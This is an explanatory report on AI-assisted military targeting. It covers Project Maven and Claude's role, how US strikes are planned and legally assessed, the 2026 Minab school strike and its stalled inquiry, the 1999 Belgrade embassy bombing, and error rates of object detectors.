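# AI-assisted targeting, civilian harm and accountability for war crimes

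## How a strike is decided and what the law requires

Targeting is the process of choosing what an armed force will attack and matching a weapon to it. Software now does part of this work by identifying vehicles in drone video, combining radar returns, satellite pictures and intercepted signals on one map, ranking possible targets and proposing weapons for them. When a strike kills civilians, investigators, lawyers and occasionally a court have to determine whether something went wrong and who, if anyone, broke the law. Their answers depend on how a strike is ordinarily decided, who takes part and what the law requires of them.

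### Maven

The best-documented targeting software belongs to the United States. On 26 April 2017, the deputy defense secretary, Bob Work, told the Pentagon to move "much faster" on AI and created the team that ran Project Maven, in the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Drones had recorded millions of hours of video, far more than analysts could watch, so the team's first task was to set algorithms to look for 38 classes of object. The department explained that year that the classes were chosen largely with the fight against Islamic State in mind.

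Google supplied some of the AI under a contract signed in September 2017. In April 2018, about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, 2018, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*).

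The programme carried on without Google. By October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing it among its own offices, and one official accused Congress of obstructing the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Meanwhile, the technology company Palantir developed the Maven Smart System, the platform on which soldiers now use Maven's data and tools. In late 2024 the platform gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude.

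A Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official at the conference credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 a day. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

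None of these figures gives the number of targets that the software proposed. Many users may never handle a target, since Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A month into the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it was still unclear how and how much US forces were relying on Maven in Iran.

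### One strike, from first report to review

Suppose US intelligence suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missiles. The steps that follow come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for targeting by forces of more than one service.

The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the operation, first sets objectives and priorities. Intelligence staff then point drones, satellites and listening equipment at anything relevant to those objectives. At this stage, image detection software marks objects such as lorries and launchers in pictures and video, and data fusion software merges the different streams. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven combining radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Chatham House notes that a deputy defence minister in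 Ukraine put the number of video streams from the front at more than 50,000 a month.

If the warehouse looks like a promising target, targeting analysts open an electronic folder on it, a set of linked pages with an identification number that contains the intelligence, planning data and legal information about it. The regional command keeps these folders in its target database, and work on them starts before hostilities begin. Analysts record what the warehouse does for the enemy, how much its loss would hurt them, how quickly they could replace it, and the exact coordinates a weapon should hit. An entry can become outdated, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on the first day of the war.

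Language models have been used at this stage. Klare writes that with Claude added, Maven could list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Some armed forces use another kind of program for possible human targets, which scores people by how closely their phone use, contacts or movements resemble those of known fighters.

The American manual divides the next step, checking the target, into vetting and validation. *Vetting* draws on the wider intelligence agencies to test whether the folder describes the place correctly, for example whether the building really is a missile store and whether it also has a civilian use. *Validation* tests whether a target of that description fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. Validation is standard,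 but vetting is optional, and the commander asks for it when the risk of a wrong description seems high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. That is a sensible reason, but it means an incorrect entry that looks routine will not get the extra scrutiny. A validation board may then apply its own tests correctly and still approve an attack on a building that does not exist as described.

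Staff also consult the no-strike list, a separate register of schools, hospitals, religious sites, embassies and other places that forces may not attack. The list protects a building only if someone has added it. Data-fusion software can help by showing recent imagery beside an old entry, if someone has collected that imagery.

Trained and certified specialists then choose a weapon and prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike may kill or injure. They use physical models of weapon effects, whose inputs include the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the bomb falls. These models differ from the machine learning used to find targets. Maven supplements this work by suggesting which unit should strike, with which munition and from which direction.

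A sample target sheet in lecture slides published by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2018), shows how much the casualty estimate can change a plan. The target is a headquarters and the weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. The sheet puts the collateral damage level at 5, which requires a casualty estimate, and lists "D:250, N:12", which evidently means 250 people by day and 12 by night. It then restricts the attack to night. Under American doctrine, no number alone is enough to decide whether to strike. If the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the region, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

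A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander decides whether to strike. Both rely on the same electronic folder, so if it describes the warehouse incorrectly, the legal opinion may be wrong too.

Commanders usually approve a list of targets. Air, land and naval commanders nominate targets, staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft, and the joint force commander accepts, changes or rejects it. The draft may include more targets than there are aircraft to strike them. The Maven software helps move strikes through the chain of command for approval, according to a 2024 Pentagon release cited by Chatham House. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described commanders choosing a target and the force to hit it by clicking on a screen.

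Planners then assign the aircraft and issue orders. Before the weapon is released, someone must positively identify the target again, by eye or with recognition software and sensors, and must keep watching for changes that would require calling off the attack.

This process can be slow or fast. The manual calls the slow version deliberate targeting. The fast version, dynamic targeting, deals with targets that turn up during the current day's operations and compresses the same work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal standard stays the same, but the target folder may contain less information. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the bomb, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

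After the attack, intelligence staff judge whether the weapon hit, whether the warehouse can still be used for storage and whether to strike again. Language models have a role here too, and Klare reports that the combined system can go through damage reports and draw up new target lists within minutes. This phase includes an assessment of collateral damage, but it is mainly meant to tell the commander whether the attack achieved its purpose. A civilian harm assessment, which examines whether civilians died in the house next door, has a different purpose and needs different evidence.

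### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the sequence above, software contributed at nearly every step and a person decided to attack. Software used this way is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or summarises possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. A simple example is a drone sent to circle over an area and dive on any radar that transmits there. The person who launches it chooses the kind of target and the area, but not the particular radar.

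People often confuse AI-assisted targeting with autonomous weapons. Castelino's report on Google placed the dispute over Maven within the debate on "killer robots", although Maven at that time labelled objects in video and did not fire weapons. The distinction has had practical consequences. Anthropic's model helped to generate target lists, but the company refused to work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Klare writes that the government barred it from supplying the US military because of that refusal.

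Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", which would make American practice decision support rather than autonomous targeting. His statement does not cover how much the approving officer knows about the target beyond what is on the screen. If the officer approves everything the system proposes, the same software becomes close to autonomous in practice.

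### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on how armed forces may conduct attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977. Its official text appears in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the treaty, but the rules on attacks also exist as customary law, which the ICRC describes in its casebook as applying both in wars between states and in civil wars. Three of these rules govern targeting.

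The rule of distinction, in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, requires the parties to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, the parties must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school, house or place of worship is not in military use.

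> An officer orders the bombing of a bakery because its owner gives speeches in favour of the enemy. The bakery contributes nothing to military action, so the attack is unlawful, even if it happens at night when nobody is inside.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

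Suppose one enemy soldier is watching a road from the roof of a block of flats where forty families live. The soldier is a lawful target, but it would be unlawful to bring down the whole block with a bomb to kill that soldier.

The treaty gives no figure for "excessive", and it requires commanders to weigh civilian lives against military gain, which have no common unit. The legal test depends on what commanders expected, so the collateral damage estimate is a central piece of evidence. But a mistake about the target also makes the estimate unreliable. If the target folder lists a building as a barracks, the staff will not count the people inside as civilians, and the estimate may be too low however carefully they run the model.

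Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must give warning where circumstances permit and, when several targets would bring a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

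> A detection program mistakes a long drainpipe on a parked lorry for a rocket launcher. A drone is overhead and a closer look would take five minutes, but the crew strikes without checking.

The lorry is a false positive, a civilian object wrongly marked as military. The program's error does not breach Article 57, but the crew's failure to take the closer look probably does, because the people who plan and decide on an attack must verify the target, whatever the source of the nomination. Much depends on whether that closer look was "feasible". It is harder to argue that there was no time to check when software can call up a fresh image in seconds, and easier when the tempo is hundreds of targets a day.

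### Civilian harm, unlawful attack, war crime

A civilian death does not by itself prove that an attack was unlawful. Suppose the planners of the warehouse strike verified that the missiles were there, expected two or three civilian deaths, chose a small bomb and attacked at night. The blast killed a watchman's family of four next door. On those facts, the attack was probably lawful. The attack on the bakery would be unlawful even if the bomb failed to explode and harmed nobody.

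An unlawful attack is a war crime only if an individual acted with the mental element the law requires, meaning intention, knowledge or recklessness. The officer who chose the bakery knew what it was and meant to hit it. The crew that destroyed the lorry believed it was firing at a launcher, and a prosecutor would have to prove far more than a missed check.

Any strike raises three questions: whether it harmed civilians, whether the attack broke the law of armed conflict, and whether a particular person committed a crime. Each requires different evidence, but people often confuse them in public argument. Klare records that in April 2026 the White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran were legitimate military ones, while news organisations were reporting wrecked civilian facilities. Both could be true if, for example, a wrecked clinic stood beside a missile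 store that was the target. If the clinic was itself the target and had no military use, the White House was wrong, but that alone would not establish that anyone had committed a crime.

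## Outdated target records and the Minab school strike

The best-documented mistake of the Iran campaign happened on its first morning, 28 February 2026, when at least two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) described the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry. Officers had aimed at the building because they believed it belonged to a naval base. It had once been part of the base, but nobody had updated the record they were using.

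### How a wrong record survives

The record of a fixed site such as a naval base starts with an analyst, who studies satellite pictures and other intelligence and decides what each building is for. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the military, does much of this work. The analyst's label and the building's position go into a database and then to the regional headquarters, which for Iran is Central Command. Officers there work out the coordinates for a weapon. Central Command's list of targets took decades to compile, and military lawyers can scrutinize it, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

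Central Command is responsible for checking the intelligence it receives. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers should update it with pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite imagery. But the age of a record can be hard to judge. For example, if an analyst adds a paragraph about a base's commander in 2025 but leaves a 2012 photograph in place, then in 2026 the record's latest edit is only a year old, while the photograph is 14 years old.

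A wrong label can go uncorrected through the whole process because weapons specialists and lawyers take the building's description from the record, and the vetting that would check it is optional.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all rely on the same record. Suppose each reviewer misses a wrong label one time in ten. If three reviewers each examine fresh evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all read the same outdated record, they will tend to make the same mistake, so the chance that all three miss it stays much closer to one in ten.

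The last check before a strike has a similar weakness. Albergotti's military sources said that reviewers recheck each target in the final 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they can send the target to image-analysis software that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who has only the old picture is unlikely to notice an anomaly, and so has little reason to request the comparison that would reveal it. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested one at Minab.

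### From naval base to school

The base belonged to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular military. Satellite pictures that The New York Times examined show that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the base from the future school. Workers removed the watchtowers near the building, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink.

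*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that dated the work slightly later. According to Bloomberg, the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch, playground markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. By either date, the change was at least eight years old when the missiles hit.

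The school could be identified from public sources. Reuters found a school website with dozens of photographs of pupils, and an entry in a local business listing. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, quotes these findings in its file on the strike.

The school kept a connection to the Guard, though such a connection does not make a school a military objective. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state bodies, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base next door, and others came from local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

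A US official told the AP that an American analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the finding had not spread widely enough among the agencies and staffs involved. The people developing targets did not know of it because, according to Bloomberg, the analyst had entered it in 2019 in a tool that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

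According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times reported the same two failures: a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. The military was also late in moving its records from an old database, MIDB, to its replacement, MARS.

The DIA had given this part of Iran little attention. Its analysts put Iranian missiles, China and North Korea ahead of the Guard's navy, The New York Times reports. The war then made that navy one of the main targets, and records that few people had needed for years were suddenly in demand.

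The school might have been spared if someone had added it to the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told the AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

### The first day of the war

The platform on which staff develop targets produced alerts that outdated intelligence needed to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. In a follow-up, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, CNN's Cohen cites two sources who said the commanders had acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

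This charge is more serious than the one in the early reports, because someone has to decide to bypass a warning. In March, officials could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data, which left open the possibility that everyone had overlooked it. The sources are anonymous, like most who have spoken about Minab, and the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm or refute their account.

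US forces were ordered in the last days of February to launch an extensive assault, and they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg found that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site; Central Command's team for such work had shrunk from ten people to one.

A rough estimate suggests that a basic check of the first day's fixed targets would have taken days, not months. If comparing a new picture of one site with its record takes half an hour, a thousand sites would take 500 hours, or a single 12-hour shift for about 42 analysts. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts working at the regional commands. The estimate is rough because the full list was surely longer than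 one day's strikes, some sites need more than half an hour, and the analysts had other work.

The Times also notes that information sometimes goes unverified when events move quickly, such as at the start of a war. That is a better excuse for failing to verify a mobile launcher than for failing to verify a building. Albergotti's sources described the Minab compound as a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and the planners could have checked it again in any year since 2017.

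That Saturday was a school day. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send the children home and started calling parents. Iran's state media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. Many families heard late. The mother of nine-year-old Sonar Salari got the call at 11:08 and phoned her husband. He reached the school at 11:20, as a missile struck, and he and Sonar both died.

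Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class, said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Nasim Neyestani, who taught a second-grade class of 22, had begun calling parents herself, and 14 of her pupils had left. She and the other eight died in the prayer room, while her classroom was left mostly intact.

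Some accounts mention three missiles instead of two. The AP could not establish how many hit the school, but satellite pictures it analyzed showed damage to at least five buildings in the compound as a whole. Weapons experts identified fragments photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that no participant in the war other than the United States is known to have.

### Counting the dead

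Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. The minimum death toll counts people it has identified by name: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars looks for independent sources for each name and does not rely on the government's list alone. It leaves two children out of the minimum because only one source names them.

The Iranian authorities' final figure is almost the same. On 9 April, Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab county, announced 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child.

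Many reports give higher numbers. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, The New York Times quoted Iranian officials on 11 March as saying at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. Double counting probably explains much of the difference, because the explosions tore many of the victims apart. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first. The prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156 after a detailed investigation that included DNA tests.

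The confusion is partly about whom the figure of 168 includes. Cohen cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182, but the prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier figure for everyone. By then the number had become a political symbol. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, and the country's negotiators with the United States called their team "Minab 168". A lower, better-supported figure was unlikely to replace it, even though the revision came from an Iranian official. The revised toll still leaves Minab among the worst American targeting errors in decades.

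### An investigation that stayed closed

American officers knew early on that the missiles were probably theirs. Within a week they had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which establish whether a weapon hit its target and what it damaged. The results indicated that the United States was responsible, but President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it.

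There is normally a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that this almost always follows a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July. A US official said that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead. The third stage would have produced evidence for the people who had to decide who was at fault.

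A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command kept it, and only a handful of officers could see the interviews with the people involved in the strike, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. The official defended the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

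On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee that he and his staff had examined 39 reported incidents and that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". He described the school as "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base". That was true of the buildings beyond the wall, but satellite pictures contradict him if he meant the school building. The base beyond the wall does not explain why the missiles hit the school.

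Members of Congress demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that month that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The report is not known to have been released since, and what the public knows of its contents comes from leaks.

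### What Maven and Claude did

Many people blamed AI within days of the strike. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. A local news site, Week in Worcester, quoted a Defense Department programmer who said the department had built a Claude-based system into many of its core operational decisions. Defense One (2026) replied that this did not quite describe Claude's role at Central Command, where the model was one part of the larger Maven Smart System.

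Accounts of what Claude did there still differ. The New York Times reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents and that Maven draws on the results. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cautions that one circulating description of the system appears to be wrong about Claude. Some of the disagreement may come from using "Claude" to mean everything Maven produced. None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the file on the Minab school.

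More is known about Maven. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound at Minab was fixed and had probably been on the target list for years. They said that people made the error and that AI would have been unlikely to make it, because software could have compared the satellite pictures or found the school's business listing. Officials also told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

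Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". This claim needs better support, because Klare also calls AI's role in the strike unclear, and The New York Times does not mention such a list in its account of the preliminary findings.

Bloomberg's investigation in September seemed to reverse the conclusion reached in March. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists faster. Some people at Central Command expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing for Minab.

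The headlines that followed put more blame on AI than the findings did. According to Erfan's title, the Pentagon blames AI, and according to the title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, investigators named Palantir's software as the origin of the strike. Both articles, however, list over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated images.

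The March and September reports are compatible because they cover different mistakes. Albergotti's sources said the school was on the target list because people had added the building when it was part of a base and then failed to remove it. Bloomberg's sources said nobody caught the mistake in February partly because some staff believed a machine was checking. That belief was also a human error, an example of automation bias. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, likewise holds the Pentagon responsible, not the software.

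Displaying a record and testing it are different functions, but a user could easily assume that Maven compares its many sources of data because it brings them together on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes AI that makes a first pass through imagery and flags objects of interest, for tasks such as counting vehicles. Software built to count lorries at a naval base will not show that one of the buildings has become a school.

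Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is plausible, since the record came from the DIA. The second depends on what Maven was supposed to do and what Palantir had told its users, and neither is public. After the strike, the company gave Maven new functions to review the underlying intelligence again and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This shows that such a check could be built within about seven months, though it does not prove that Palantir was at fault.

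### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States had previously bombed the wrong building because of bad records. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

The CIA had the correct street address for the arms agency but not its exact position. An officer estimated the position by comparing street numbers with those on a parallel street. This method may be accurate enough to find the right neighbourhood, but it is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb. The spot the officer picked was the embassy, a few hundred metres from the arms agency.

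The military's databases recorded embassies as places to avoid and should have revealed the mistake, but they still had the address that China's embassy had left in 1996. The maps were also out of date. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues about it, but nobody stopped the attack.

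George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees.

The errors in the Belgrade records would have been hard to catch even with better software. A program that compared the databases would have found no conflict, because they all held the same old address for the embassy. Satellite pictures would not have helped much either, because the embassy looked like an office building. Diplomats who had visited the embassy knew where it was, but no targeting database contained its correct location. Software could have caught the CIA's error in estimating the arms agency's location by checking the agency's address against the coordinates, but only with an accurate street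 map of Belgrade. Today a language model with internet access could look up an embassy's address in seconds.

A government computer already held the 2019 finding that would have corrected the Minab target record. A simple program that matched analysts' notes to target records by coordinates would have shown that finding to the people developing targets, without any need for AI. Image-comparison software could have detected the new walls and the playground, and a web search could have found the school's name. Ordinary software could do all of this in February 2026.

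Commanders bypassed warnings that the records were old, so software could not have made them act on what it found. But the military could have set its targeting platform to refuse approval for any old record until someone had looked at a new image. On a list with many old records, that rule would have delayed a large part of the first day's strikes, which is presumably why commanders wanted to be able to bypass the warnings.

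## Errors in detecting objects from images and video

The school in Minab was on a target list because people had added the building to it years earlier. A missile launcher on a lorry has no such entry because it moves, so someone has to find it in recent images before anyone can strike it. Maven began with this kind of search, known as object detection. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, describes object detection as Maven's core function.

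### How a detector works

Developers train a detector on labelled images. People draw a box around each object of interest in an image and label it, for example as "lorry" or "launcher". The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* reports that Maven's training data contains at least 4 million images labelled in this way.

In training, the model produces its own boxes and labels for a picture. A formula measures how far these are from the ones people made, and the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the difference. This cycle repeats many times. Developers then test the finished detector on labelled pictures kept out of training, because a model can score well on pictures it has in effect memorised.

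In use, the detector takes a new, unlabelled picture and outputs a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it finds. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the label is right only if developers have compared the detector's scores with its results on similar pictures and adjusted the scores to match.

Whoever sets up the system chooses a threshold, and the screen shows only detections that score above it. If the threshold is 0.5 and a lorry carrying drainpipes scores 0.62 as a launcher, a box appears around the lorry. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove that box, but it would also remove the box around a real launcher, half hidden by a tree, that scored 0.66.

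Early Maven algorithms assessed each video frame separately, so an object might score above the threshold in one frame and below it in the next, making its box flicker on and off. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a 2026 book about Maven, said that during the first trials in Somalia the flicker distracted analysts, the software marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob could hide whatever the person was carrying on one shoulder. Today's Maven Smart System uses yellow boxes, and CSIS notes that analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

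### Precision, recall and rare targets

To measure a detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew on the same pictures. They usually count a detection as correct if the label matches and the two boxes overlap enough, often by at least half of the area that they cover together. Two measures matter most:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

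If the targets are launchers, a true positive is a launcher that the system marks, a false positive is something else that it marks as a launcher, and a false negative is a launcher that it misses. Precision is the share of marked objects that are launchers, and recall is the share of launchers that the system marks. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-launchers that the system marks as launchers.

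Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, mostly cars, lorries and farm machinery, and 200 of them are launchers. A detector with 90 percent recall marks 180 of the launchers. If its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, it also marks 98 of the 9,800 other objects. Of the 278 marked objects, 65 percent are launchers. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one or two of the numbers.

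| Situation | Launchers among 10,000 objects | Recall | False-alarm rate | Launchers marked | Other objects marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 200 | 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Familiar terrain, higher threshold | 200 | 70% | 0.2% | 140 | 20 | 88% |
| Familiar terrain, fewer launchers | 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 200 | 30% | 5% | 60 | 490 | 11% |

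Raising the threshold removes most of the false positives, but the detector now misses 60 launchers instead of 20. No setting avoids both errors, so someone has to decide which is worse, and that depends partly on where the war is fought. Manson told Hendrix that people in the programme expected the US to accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. That reasoning is sound only if fishing boats and merchant ships have left the area.

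The detector in the third row is as good as the one in the first, but most of its boxes are wrong because the 1 percent of ordinary vehicles it mistakes for launchers far outnumber the real launchers. This could easily happen during a war. As strikes destroy launchers, they become rarer among the vehicles the detector sees, and its precision falls even though the detector hasn't changed. A unit that learned to trust the boxes in the first week might therefore be wrong to keep trusting them a month later.

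In unfamiliar terrain, nearly nine in ten of the system's boxes are wrong, and it still misses 140 launchers. Yet if accuracy means the share of all 10,000 objects classified correctly, the system is 93.7 percent accurate there, compared with 98.8 percent in the first row. A program that never marked anything would be 98 percent accurate. A single accuracy figure for a targeting system therefore means little unless its publisher explains what it measures.

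### Maven's published figures

Most published figures for Maven lack that explanation. The earliest come from December 2017, when the team tried its algorithms on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Defense One (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week and several software updates.

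The first trials in Somalia, which began around the same time, went worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's detections there were wrong, which means a precision below 50 percent. This does not contradict the 80 percent from the Middle East, since the two reports may use different measures, and the terrain and cameras may also have differed.

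The best-known comparison with human analysts dates from 2024. In tests on single pictures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time.

But analysts cannot look at every picture. CSIS quotes a 2022 estimate that one person would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellites of one company, Maxar. If both percentages measure recall, targets are spread evenly, and analysts have time for one picture in ten, they would find 8.4 percent of all targets, while the software, running on every picture, would find 60 percent. This is the main argument for using a detector that is worse than a trained person. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, similarly writes that algorithms can surpass people at recognising objects "at scale,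 but not necessarily in accuracy".

All these figures are out of date, because developers have retrained Maven's models many times since. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's work on imagery, and its undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements models that "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may well be true, since computer vision has advanced quickly, but the agency gives no figures for the claim and does not name the objects, the terrain or the human analysts in the comparison.

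Reports of individual finds are more common than test results. Maven has spotted rocket launchers in Yemen and Iranian missiles on their way to Israel, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. During a live raid in the early period, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. These finds show that the system can be useful, but they are all true positives, which aren't enough to calculate precision or recall.

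### Snow, dust and decoys

A detector is most reliable on pictures like the ones in its training data. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, an eight-metre lorry is about 27 pixels long and eight wide, so the detector can use little besides its outline, its shadow and its contrast with the ground. If most of the training pictures show lorries on dry earth under a high sun, a lorry in snow differs from them in all three.

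Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that in February 2022 the American team supporting Ukraine had algorithms that did not suit Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered new satellite images, had contractors retrain the models overnight and used pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Kraus writes that by May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day.

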